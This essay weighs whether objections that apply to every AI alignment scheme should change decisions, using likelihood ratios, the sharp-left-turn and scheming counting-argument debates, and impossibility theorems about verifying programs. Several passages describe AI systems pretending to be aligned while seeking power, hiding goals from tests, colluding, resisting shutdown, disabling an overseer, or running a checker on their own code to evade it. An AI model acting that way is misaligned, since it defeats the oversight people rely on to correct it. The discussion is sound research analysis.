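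Critics doubt that the law captures what evidence is. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) counts the limit to simple hypotheses as a restriction on the account. In a familiar puzzle, the top card of a shuffled deck turns out to be the ace of diamonds. This result was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, but had a probability of 1 in 52 if the deck is ordinary. Under the law, the card therefore favors the trick deck by a ratio of 52 to 1. Almost nobody would believe in the trick deck on that basis, because such decks are so rare.

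A defender can reply that favoring a hypothesis is different from making it probable. The philosopher Elliott Sober goes further and treats the law as a fallback for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities to the hypotheses, according to *Evidence and Evolution*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone who thinks any figure for u is guesswork could follow him and still hold that the objection favors "no scheme works". But they could not decide from that alone whether to build, because the decision depends on whether u is above or below the threshold.

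The size of the likelihood ratio doesn't settle that decision either, because weak evidence can be enough to change it when u is already close to the threshold. Under Royall's benchmarks, as Zhang reports them, a ratio above 8 is fairly strong evidence and 32 marks strong evidence. The objection has a ratio of only 2, yet it changes the decision. An objection that raised u from 0.02 to 0.30 would have a ratio of about 21, but A would still be worth 0.42 and people should still build.

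### When the ranking does change

The factor 1 − u cancels only if the obstacle defeats every scheme completely, all failures are equally bad and no scheme costs more than another. The table changes these assumptions one at a time. In each of the last three rows, the objection moves the lead from A to B.

| Change to the example | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
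| B sometimes survives the obstacle | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| People catch some of B's failures in time | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| A costs more than B | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Unequal exposure to the objection is the most obvious way the ranking can change. A workaround that preserves half of B's conditional success brings B level with A. If the workaround preserves two thirds, B has a 0.30 chance of succeeding despite the obstacle, and its overall chance after the objection is 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39, against 0.36 for A. Someone who can decline to build, and values that option at 0.40, should still use neither scheme, so the new order matters only to people who value not building less or who cannot decline.

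Some real schemes do seem more exposed to objections than others. Dung and Mai find that training on human feedback shares almost all its failure modes with two cheap, related methods. One replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and the other uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, so an objection to that procedure probably won't change their ranking relative to each other much.

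Two objections that both sound like bad news for the whole field could push the ranking of debate and representation engineering in opposite directions. Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. If a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, it might fool this technique, while a debating opponent might expose the pretense. If AI systems tend to collude, that undermines debate but not representation engineering. Dung and Mai's table records only whether a failure mode applies, so counting the marks against each technique would not show which one is more likely to work.

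The ranking can change even when the obstacle defeats both schemes equally, because how a scheme fails matters more when success is less likely. Suppose people notice 40% of B's failures in time to switch the system off, which leaves them no worse off than if they had never built it. Not building it is worth 0.40, so each failure of B is now worth 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 on average instead of 0. After the objection, B is worth 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.16, or about 0.39.

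This depends on people being able to see the failures the obstacle causes. In Soares's sharp left turn, a system looks well behaved until it is too capable to stop. If the shared obstacle is like that, people catch only the failures that have other causes, and B is worth (1 − u) × (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.16), or about 0.54 × (1 − u). A is worth 0.60 × (1 − u), so it stays ahead. A critic who favors B because its failures are visible has to say whether they would still be visible if the objection were right.

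When people can see a failure coming, they can also switch schemes. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if resistance to shutdown became a recognizable problem, it would help to have a way to train systems less prone to it. A reserve is more useful when a scheme's faults appear early.

A shared objection can change the decision by shrinking A's lead. If A requires extra money and effort worth 0.10 on the value scale, and developers spend it whether or not the scheme works, then A is worth choosing before the objection, when its lead is 0.11, but not afterwards, when its lead is 0.09. A loss of performance doesn't have this effect, because it matters mainly if the scheme succeeds and people have to live with a weaker system. It lowers the value of success, so the expected loss shrinks along with the chance of success and the order stays the same. Dung and Mai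 say that what developers give up for safety is often performance. They worry more that developers will refuse to accept this loss and use something less safe, in which case A's estimated chance of success overstates what choosing A would achieve.

A slow scheme may arrive after a rival has built something dangerous, but the extra time may also let researchers solve the shared obstacle. Before the objection, B would only reach 0.45, level with A, even if researchers were certain to solve the obstacle. After the objection, B overtakes A if the delay gives researchers a better than even chance of solving it, because the probability that the obstacle remains unsolved for B then falls below 0.20.

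Developers may not have to pick just one scheme. If A and B work well together, either is enough for safety and their other failures are independent, both fail only 0.40 × 0.55 = 22% of the time when there is no shared obstacle. Together they would be worth 0.60 × 0.78, or about 0.47, after the objection, and building would again beat not building. It is doubtful that real schemes combine so neatly. Dung and Mai think that human feedback and representation engineering fit together easily, but that the debate scheme assumes a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, which is not how developers train today's leading models. However many schemes developers combine, the shared obstacle still limits their chance of success to 1 − u, which is 0.60 after the objection.

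## When universality counts against the objection itself

An objection's universality counts against it only if it applies to something that worked. Developers sometimes answer an objection to every alignment scheme by saying that an argument against everything must contain a mistake. But nobody has yet relied on an alignment scheme to control an AI that could overpower humanity, so an objection to every such scheme contradicts nothing anyone has seen, and the schemes might all fail.

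An objection proves too much if its reasoning would also establish something known to be false. One example is the argument that no amount of testing can prove a system safe, so any scheme that relies on tests will fail. The premise is true, but it is just as true of airliners, which rely on tests and hardly ever crash, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A critic could make the weaker claim that testing leaves some risk, but hardly anyone denies that.

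In the classic example, nearly a thousand years old, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is by definition the greatest being anyone can conceive of, and that existing is greater than not existing, so God must exist. Gaunilo, a monk of the same period, replied that the same steps would prove that a perfect island exists. There is no such island, so Anselm's argument must go wrong somewhere, even if nobody can say where.

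Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* finds that people who say an argument proves too much may mean that one of its premises is false, that its logic is invalid, or only that it gives inconclusive support. The third meaning usually fits arguments about AI best, because most of them try to show that failure is likely, not certain. The charge fails if the argument isn't parallel to the one it is compared with. Someone defending an objection to every alignment scheme therefore has to find a relevant difference between advanced AI and whatever has already worked, just as Anselm's defenders have to find one between a greatest being and a greatest island.

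### How probable was the objection anyway?

We can describe the fault with a likelihood ratio. The evidence is that critics found an objection of a certain quality and that it survived the replies. Suppose this had a 90% chance of happening if there is an unsolved shared obstacle and a 45% chance if there isn't. The ratio is 2, so u, the probability of such an obstacle, rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If the chance without an obstacle is instead 82%, the ratio is only about 1.1, and u rises to about 0.27.

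The two cases differ only in the second percentage, which people tend to forget. We can estimate it roughly by asking how often critics have made equally persuasive objections to projects that went on to succeed. If they nearly always have, the objection should barely change anyone's mind. An objection that proves too much is an extreme case, because the critic could have made it whether or not the project was going to work.

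Having many skilled critics makes this worse. Suppose that each critic has a 40% chance of finding a persuasive objection if there is an obstacle and a 20% chance if there isn't, and that they work independently:

| Number of critics | At least one succeeds, obstacle | At least one succeeds, no obstacle | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 92% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 1.1 |
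| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1.01 |

With twenty critics, learning that one of them has found a persuasive objection is almost uninformative. Learning that none had found one would be far more informative. With ten critics, it would lower u from 0.25 to about 0.02. It also helps to know how many succeeded. If five out of ten did, without borrowing the idea from one another, the ratio would be about 7.6.

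Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* He imagines someone hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The seller can't lie but can leave things out. If he mentions that the box has a blue stamp, and blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds, a buyer should still wonder what he has left out. *Biased information as anti-information* argues that a one-sided selection of arguments can rationally move a listener toward the opposite conclusion. If a determined critic's best objection is weaker than you would expect if all alignment schemes shared an obstacle, hearing it should make you less worried.

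How well the listener can judge arguments matters too. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right, then finding the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted each other. He concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, convincingness is no evidence, and he should keep his earlier opinion. He applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. An AI researcher and a newcomer could therefore find the same objection equally persuasive and be right to give it different weights.

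Some persuasive arguments are still good evidence. For many false claims, even a clever advocate with plenty of time can't make a case that survives an informed reply. So when critics are almost certain to find some objection, most of the evidence comes from whether the objection survives a reply. Its survival is evidence only if a good reply could have defeated it.

### Christiano asks for examples

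Soares's "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behavior does not. The dispute over it was partly about whether any reply could defeat the objection. In a comment on Soares's review of alignment plans, Christiano complained that the argument was too vague for him to tell what was supposed to go wrong.

Christiano tried to fill in the details himself by listing four ways a system might gain abilities outside its original training. The system might search for good ideas internally. Patterns of thought that were good at gaining influence might take over inside it. It might reason about how to think better, or it might adopt new algorithms that brought their own alignment problems. Christiano thought some of these were real problems but didn't see one that ruled out his approach. For example, he hoped that an aligned system choosing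 how to think would try to stay aligned, and would treat a risky new algorithm as a problem to solve. That assumes alignment has worked up to that point, which is much of what Soares doubts.

Christiano thinks a general objection should be drawn from particular failures, as in his own method of merging failure stories. If the pattern is real, researchers should be able to point to it in any particular case. He didn't think anyone had found the sharp left turn this way. Existing schemes already fail for more basic reasons that people can describe, such as a model that deceives its trainers or a debater that exploits the judge's weaknesses.

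He illustrated this with a parody, which he admitted was not a fair summary of the other side. A cryptographer notices that proposals for secure communication are vulnerable to "man-in-the-middle" attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts two people's messages and can alter them. The cryptographer tries to improve how people get each other's encryption keys. A skeptic replies that the real difficulty is that "security is really hard" and accuses the cryptographer of ignoring unknown dangers.

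The skeptic is right that security is hard, but would say so whether or not the system was going to hold up, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Nothing the cryptographer built would refute the claim. By contrast, someone can check the cryptographer's own worry, that an attacker could get between the two parties, and drop it if no attacker could.

John Wentworth thought that Christiano was assuming away the hard part. He argued that the main difficulty may be finding a faithful concrete version of a problem, in which case a researcher who works only on already concrete problems will automatically fail. Similar bottlenecks tend to turn up in one strategy after another, long before anyone can state them precisely. Wentworth wanted researchers to look for the pattern behind them and mostly ignore strategies that didn't address it. He compared waiting for a formal statement to saying that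 nobody has any idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a large trial is finished. He also worried that Christiano's method would miss dangers nobody had thought of.

Christiano answered that "concrete" doesn't mean "formalized". He was asking for examples of the difficulty, an account of how it defeats particular approaches, and a willingness to revise the picture if the problem didn't appear where expected. He agreed that a vague sense of a deep problem could be useful, but thought the way to learn about it was to attack specific instances. He conceded that a good argument for failure that never led to a concrete story would be a problem for his method, but he didn't know of one. Wentworth replied that he basically accepted this.

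Another commenter added a third character to the parody, an engineer working on quantum computers. A cryptographer can defend against every attack on a list and still rely on an assumption that fails everywhere at once. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption widely used today, however carefully people exchanged their keys. This objection is both very broad and concrete, because a critic can name the assumption and show which calculation the attacker would perform.

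Soares is more specific than the skeptic in the parody, since he offers an analogy with evolution and two reasons for expecting the same of AI. Still, the lack of worked examples should count as some evidence against the sharp left turn. Suppose researchers would have had a 30% chance of producing a convincing concrete case by now if the sharp left turn were real, and no chance if it weren't. Their failure to produce one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70. If the sharp left turn were the only possible shared obstacle, u would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19. The harder Wentworth thinks it is to make such a problem concrete, the smaller this reduction should be.

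### Counting the AIs that might scheme

Belrose and Pope (2024) made a clearer accusation of proving too much in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticized an argument that AIs will engage in "scheming", which means pretending to be aligned while planning to gain power for their own purposes. That argument applies to any alignment method that selects a model by how well it behaves in training.

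Belrose and Pope took the argument from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this argument, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it get the chance to pursue that goal later. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest models, so training will probably produce a schemer.

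Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. To do well on new examples, a neural network has to learn a fairly specific function. A network that only memorizes its training examples can do anything at all on the rest, so many more networks memorize than generalize. By this reasoning, training will probably produce a network that memorizes, but networks routinely generalize.

They did the calculation for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has more than 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems and generalized, even though the share of functions fitting those 992 that also get even half of the other problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

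Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks can be built by deliberately training some to do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others. Their internal settings were often similar to those of good networks, yet ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope attribute the fault to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favor some of them. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so the number of possible functions is little evidence of which one it will produce. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to a creationist argument that evolution could never have found useful proteins because they are such a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Evolution did find them, because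 natural selection doesn't draw proteins at random.

Carlsmith had already said that he put more weight on a weaker version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further account of why training would avoid them. In his reply to the essay, he imagined a man named Bob eating out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should think Bob probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that on another day he went golfing, although the town has a thousand movie theaters and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the movies, but we should probably still think he ate Chinese food.

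To change that expectation, we would need to know something about Bob's taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith wanted to know why training favors networks that generalize, and whether the same tendency also favors honest models. If that tendency is a preference for simplicity, it might even help schemers, whose goals can be very simple.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected instead that the parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* counts functions when it should count programs. Suppose you fit a program to points that lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, but a huge number of programs compute it, because anyone can take the shortest one and add useless code. If you count programs, more of them compute the line than memorize the points. A correct counting argument would therefore have predicted that networks generalize, and the parody doesn't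 refute it. One of the essay's authors replied that facts about idealized computer programs may not carry over to neural networks. Hubinger said he had brought them up only to show where the essay's reasoning went wrong.

Years later, in a comment that mentions GPT-5, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting goals and comparing their simplicity amount to the same thing, since a simpler description leaves more details unspecified. He agreed that counting is a reason to think a network is less likely to be capable of sophisticated deception. But the debate is about powerful AI, which is assumed to have that ability, and an AI that has it could behave well in training with almost any goal. He persuaded one reader, who had grudgingly given the essay +9 for its central point, to lower the score to +1.

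*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) returns to the principle of indifference and argues that a "random" goal, like a "random" line in a nineteenth-century puzzle, has no definite meaning until you say how you are choosing it. In the puzzle, you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle.

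A commenter then accused this essay of proving too much as well, because it seemed to rule out all probabilistic reasoning about new situations. The author replied that the essay made a weaker claim, which was that counting can provide some evidence but deserves less weight the further the counting method is from how developers actually train AI.

That verdict also seems about right to me for the strict version of the argument, but it doesn't justify everything Belrose and Pope concluded.

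An argument that proves too much has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so discarding it returns us to the probability we had before hearing it. Belrose and Pope went much lower, putting the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support that figure, so they need evidence that training actively selects against schemers. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape.

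Belrose defended the words "no evidence" in the title as a fair description of a negligible amount. One commenter went further and took the weakness of the argument as slight evidence against scheming, because he would have expected capable researchers to find better arguments if scheming were a real danger.

### Retries and adversaries

People who defend a universal objection against the charge of proving too much often say that past engineering successes are a poor comparison, because engineers could try again after a failure and what they were building wasn't trying to outwit them. With a sufficiently powerful AI, they might get only one chance, and the system might be trying to outwit them.

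The point about retries is a strong one. If each attempt succeeds one time in five, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time. A long record of eventual success is therefore compatible with a poor chance of getting it right the first time. First attempts are the more useful comparison, and they are often less impressive. When the agent in the coin experiment learned to go to the coin's usual location, the researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes. One commenter cited this as a sign that networks learn what people intend more easily than counting suggests. That is fair, but the researchers had to know about the problem before they could fix it.

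However, a few retries and repairs can't explain why the strict counting argument was wrong. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the 992 addition problems, no realistic number of attempts would produce a network that could add.

The point about adversaries is stronger. Developers can detect memorization by testing a network on examples they held back, because a network that has memorized its training data has no reason or ability to hide it. A schemer would try to pass the test. This difference is part of why scheming would be dangerous, so it wasn't added later to protect the argument. It defends the worry about scheming against the parody, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce a schemer.

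The defense works only if the difference affects how the objection says things will go wrong. The critic should also look for past cases with the same feature. Computer security has capable adversaries, and its record is mixed. People do build useful and reasonably safe systems, but often only after someone has broken an earlier version. That supports a critic who worries about having only one attempt, and counts against one who thinks an intelligent opponent makes every safeguard hopeless.

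The same standard applies to the comparisons the critic favors. Someone who dismisses today's neural networks as too different from a superintelligence has to explain why human evolution is a better guide. One commenter on Soares's review argued that it isn't, and that AI training more closely resembles the way a person develops values by learning during life. Natural selection also had an enormous number of retries.

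The defense makes an objection untestable when the critic explains away every success by finding a new difference but counts every failure as confirmation. This is inconsistent with the rules of probability. Suppose a critic says that a system would be just as likely to pass a safety test whether or not there is a shared obstacle. The system must then be just as likely to fail in both cases, since the chances of passing and failing add up to 1. Both results therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and neither is evidence for or against the objection.

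Soares is consistent about this, at least for the early successes he imagines, because he would not count them as much evidence either way. His case therefore has to rest on other arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the broader complaint that he and Yudkowsky offer no theory that data could prove wrong. An untestable objection can still be true, and a disaster that happens only once may give no warning. But tests can't make such an objection more probable.

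A critic can often avoid this by naming a result in advance. In a 2022 discussion, Christiano described a result he thought would be convincing, in which an AI behaves well as long as its overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer once it is capable enough, with no earlier failed attempts. Suppose a critic gives a carefully designed laboratory experiment a 70% chance of showing this if there is a shared obstacle and 20% if there isn't. Seeing it would raise u from 0.25 to about 0.54, and not seeing it would lower u to about 0.11.

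## What impossibility theorems do and do not say about risk

Some universal objections have been proved mathematically, so they need no experimental support. An impossibility theorem applies to every scheme of the kind it describes, and no past success can refute it. A defender can only reject one of its assumptions or deny that the critics' conclusion follows from it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses such theorems to help argue that alignment has no general solution. But the theorems are about guarantees, and inferring a probability of catastrophe from the lack of a guarantee requires a further premise about which systems people will actually have to judge.

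### From the halting problem to alignment

In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether one program could work out, for every other program, whether it would eventually finish or run forever. This is the halting problem, and no program can solve it. If somebody claimed to have a solver, we could write a new program that runs the solver on the new program's own code and then does the opposite of what the solver predicts. The new program would loop forever if the solver predicted that it would finish, and stop if the solver predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

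Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behavior, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is under a hundred lines long, because that depends on how the code is written, and anyone can check it by counting the lines.

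Alignment fits the description. A program that does nothing never takes a forbidden action, and it is easy to write one that does. The derivation is short:

1. Choose a forbidden action, and suppose that a checker can always tell whether a program will ever take it.
2. Take any program P. Write a second program, Q, that runs P in isolation, so that nothing P does has any outside effect, and then takes the forbidden action if P finishes.
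3. Q obeys the rule exactly when P runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore settle whether P finishes. Nothing can settle that for every P, so the checker can't exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more direct route, in which an AI model runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the code passes.

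The theorem shows that no checker can be right about every program, but it allows for one that is right about a huge number of them, including all the ones anybody cares about.

### A gatekeeper for programs written by AI

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out what this means for an AI assistant that writes small programs. A gatekeeper that knows the rules and has no time limit decides from the code alone whether each program may run. The first rule is that a program must never perform a particular operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The second is that a published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program was given. The third is that every customer must eventually get an answer.

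The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that the two rulebooks cannot both be complete for any of the three rules.

A violation of the first rule can always be proved. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, anyone can show this by running it for 5,000 steps. Compliance is harder to prove, because a program that has kept the safe closed for 5,000 steps may open it at step 5,001. Some safe programs are easy to certify, such as those whose code has no instruction for opening the safe, but no system of certificates covers all the safe ones. The other two rules are harder still, because no system of certificates covers all the violations either. A customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and a report that seems to have stopped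 short may only be slow.

One of the examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every test that anyone could realistically run. A proof of the conjecture would certify this program but leave others uncertified.

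For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that it fails to certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe only if it finds one. The rulebook can't certify this program, because the program would then find the certificate and act unsafely. So the search never succeeds, and the program stays safe.

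A time limit removes the impossibility, but checking can still be slow. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour and observe the result. But no gatekeeper can always be right and always be much faster than that, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight gatekeepers. The one that simulated the program for its whole time limit was right every time, and all the faster ones were wrong at every time limit tried. Real computers are finite, which in principle makes every question about them answerable, but a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and the checking time can grow just as fast.

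Pérez-Acle then measured how often ordinary programs cause trouble, using 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe. The gatekeeper ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe stayed closed. For the longest programs, the share of unsafe ones that got through was:

| Length of the test | Unsafe programs wrongly permitted |
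|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

With 64 steps, the test missed two of the roughly 35,000 unsafe programs in the sample. With 128 steps or more, it missed none. These figures exclude programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could not establish. Under the rule about secrets, between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, failed however long the test ran. Pérez-Acle examined these failures in the longer tests, and every one was a program that published the same endless report at two different speeds.

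Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial, not typical". The random programs aren't a sample of what AI agents write, though, and Pérez-Acle says that a different mix would give different rates. The paper states that it does not claim finite rules are impossible, since each of the three has a short, exact statement. It also does not claim that the agents now in use fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless, and it gives no probability of harm.

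A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It can reject every program that isn't on a list it can check, provided the list includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. Some operating systems already do this for small programs that extend their core. The verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

### Systems built to be checkable

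Melo and colleagues reply to the theorem in a similar way. Developers can start with a few components proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so they never have to work out whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. This method can produce infinitely many systems with the property. Rice's theorem does not rule it out, because the way each system is built proves that it has the property.

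They emphasize building systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could check the output for each. This makes the problem decidable, but checking every case is infeasible in practice, since an input of only 100 bits already gives about 10³⁰ cases. More practically, they suggest a filter in which a "judge" function examines each output and the system returns a harmless substitute for any that is unacceptable. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, regardless of the network inside it.

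The guarantee of halting is easy to lose. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of steps always halts, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not, and a judge that evaluates one output at a time may never evaluate the result of the whole process. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state.

They concede that a system that always halts may be misaligned, and that checking it may still take too long. They also assume that somebody can write the judge, though they call writing it the main practical difficulty. In the diamond example, a judge that looked only at the camera's video would approve a convincing fake. So their reply answers the objection from Rice's theorem but leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved.

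In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that halting helps only with one fixed system. An AGI might rewrite itself, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help either, because someone would have to verify the supervisor.

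This is Rice's theorem again, applied to modifications instead of programs, and a similar reply applies. Developers could allow only modifications proven to preserve the property. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably regards such restrictions as giving up some of the system's generality, but the disagreement is then about how much usefulness a provable system would lose, which computability theory does not determine.

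### Two results with more assumptions

Rice's theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) tries to cover real neural networks too. Agarwal claims that a method of certifying alignment can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it never passes a misaligned system, it never rejects an aligned one, and it runs in a reasonable time.

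The claim mainly assumes that the class of systems is very expressive and that alignment means good behavior on all possible inputs, not just a fixed list. For ordinary networks, Agarwal also assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Agarwal notes that today's language models are not the idealized computers that Rice's theorem requires, because their context and numerical precision are limited. For them the barrier is computing time, and a problem that is slow to solve in the worst case can still be manageable in most cases.

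Half of the argument also assumes, though Agarwal doesn't list this, that the checker learns about a system only by trying inputs. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 for any number above a threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a checker that tries no input in that range can't tell them apart. A checker that could read the thresholds could tell immediately which system is aligned. Reading a real network's parameters tells us far less, but the example doesn't show that looking inside is useless.

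One of the five arguments in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. Yao assumes that the systems are highly expressive, that a safe system causes no catastrophe on any input, that risk never falls as alignment errors increase, and that society tolerates less risk as AI grows more powerful. The second assumption makes a total guarantee the standard of safety.

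Yao also argues that safe systems are vanishingly rare among possible ones. In a simulation, only 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen policies fell below a set hazard level. This argument has the same weakness as the strict counting argument about scheming, because training doesn't choose policies at random. Yao calls alignment through machine learning a logical contradiction, but later writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility".

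### From "never certain" to "probably misaligned"

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) goes further than any of these theorems. He says he has proved that researchers can never reliably align language models or interpret what they have learned. A model can face an unlimited variety of situations, and tests cover only a tiny part of them. Arvan compares two rules a model might have learned: tell humans the truth, or tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. Every observation before then fits both rules equally well. Studying the model's internal workings doesn't help, he argues, because that evidence also comes from a limited set of cases.

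That date has passed without an AI taking power, but anyone can substitute a later one, so no amount of evidence can refute the argument. The same reasoning applies to anything we know from experience, so we learn little about AI in particular from it. For example, all the evidence that a bridge is sound also fits the theory that it will be sound only until next Tuesday. Philosophers have discussed this problem for centuries, and people still rely on what they know from experience.

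In terms of likelihood ratios, Arvan has shown that tests have a ratio of 1 between two rules that agree on every test. The tests therefore leave the odds between those rules unchanged, and those odds could already strongly favor honesty. Even infinitely many dishonest rules can have a small total probability. If the first has a probability of 0.0005 and each later one has half the probability of the one before, their total probability is only 0.001.

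Arvan could reply that a misaligned AI, unlike a bridge, has a reason to hide its goals until it is powerful. He does say that models can detect when people are testing them and that hiding is the best strategy for a misaligned one. He also points out that no safety test has ever put a model in real control of humanity. These are much better reasons to worry, but they are empirical claims about AI systems, not part of a proof.

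He also moves from what researchers can never know to what would probably happen. If language models were misaligned, he writes, people would probably find out only after the models had hidden it for long enough to do harm. Even if he is right, this is only about how likely late discovery is when a model is misaligned. The proof doesn't show how likely a model is to be misaligned.

His own remedy shows that certainty isn't needed. Arvan thinks AI can become "adequately aligned" in the way people do, through policing, military force and social pressure. But any person's past conduct also fits infinitely many rules, including ones on which they turn violent next year. If deterrence can work well enough on people without a proof, then the lack of a proof is not enough to show that alignment will fail. (Whether anyone could police a much more capable AI is another matter.)

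### What became of antivirus software

Computer security researchers have known of a theorem like this for about forty years. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program by examining the code. He imagined a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it.

Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, mention a small hole in this proof. If the detector is itself a virus, a program that runs it spreads an infection, so the detector can correctly call that program a virus. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem. Other researchers showed that no detector can recognize some theoretical viruses without false alarms, even if it has to recognize only one such virus, and however well people understand that virus.

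Cohen noted that for any particular virus, there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector, there is a virus that can evade it. He did not conclude that defense was pointless, and suggested accepting false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses.

Selçuk and colleagues describe a research tool that compares programs with templates of malicious behavior, a task that is undecidable in general. In one trial, it caught all fourteen variants of two families of email worms. It missed a third family because of a gap in the prototype, not because of undecidability. Another tool looked for hidden behavior that starts only on a trigger, such as a certain date, and found it in every real sample tested, taking 2 to 28 minutes for each.

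Evans adds in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a defender doesn't always have to classify a program. A computer can run a suspicious program on temporary copies of its files and then discard them, so the program can't infect anything permanently. The simplest version of this also stops useful programs from saving their work, so the difficulty is to prevent harm while still letting useful programs function.

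In 2014, a senior vice president at Symantec, a leading antivirus maker, declared that antivirus "is dead", as Hackett (2014) reported in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*. According to PBS, the executive said that antivirus programs let through about 55% of attacks but still brought in 40% of the company's revenue. The market survived, and AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026) covers 20 security products for home users, seven of which earned the testing firm's highest award.

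Cohen's theorem held both when these products worked well and when they worked badly, so it can't explain the difference. Forecasting the miss rate in 2014 required knowing how quickly attackers were changing their methods and how quickly defenders could respond.

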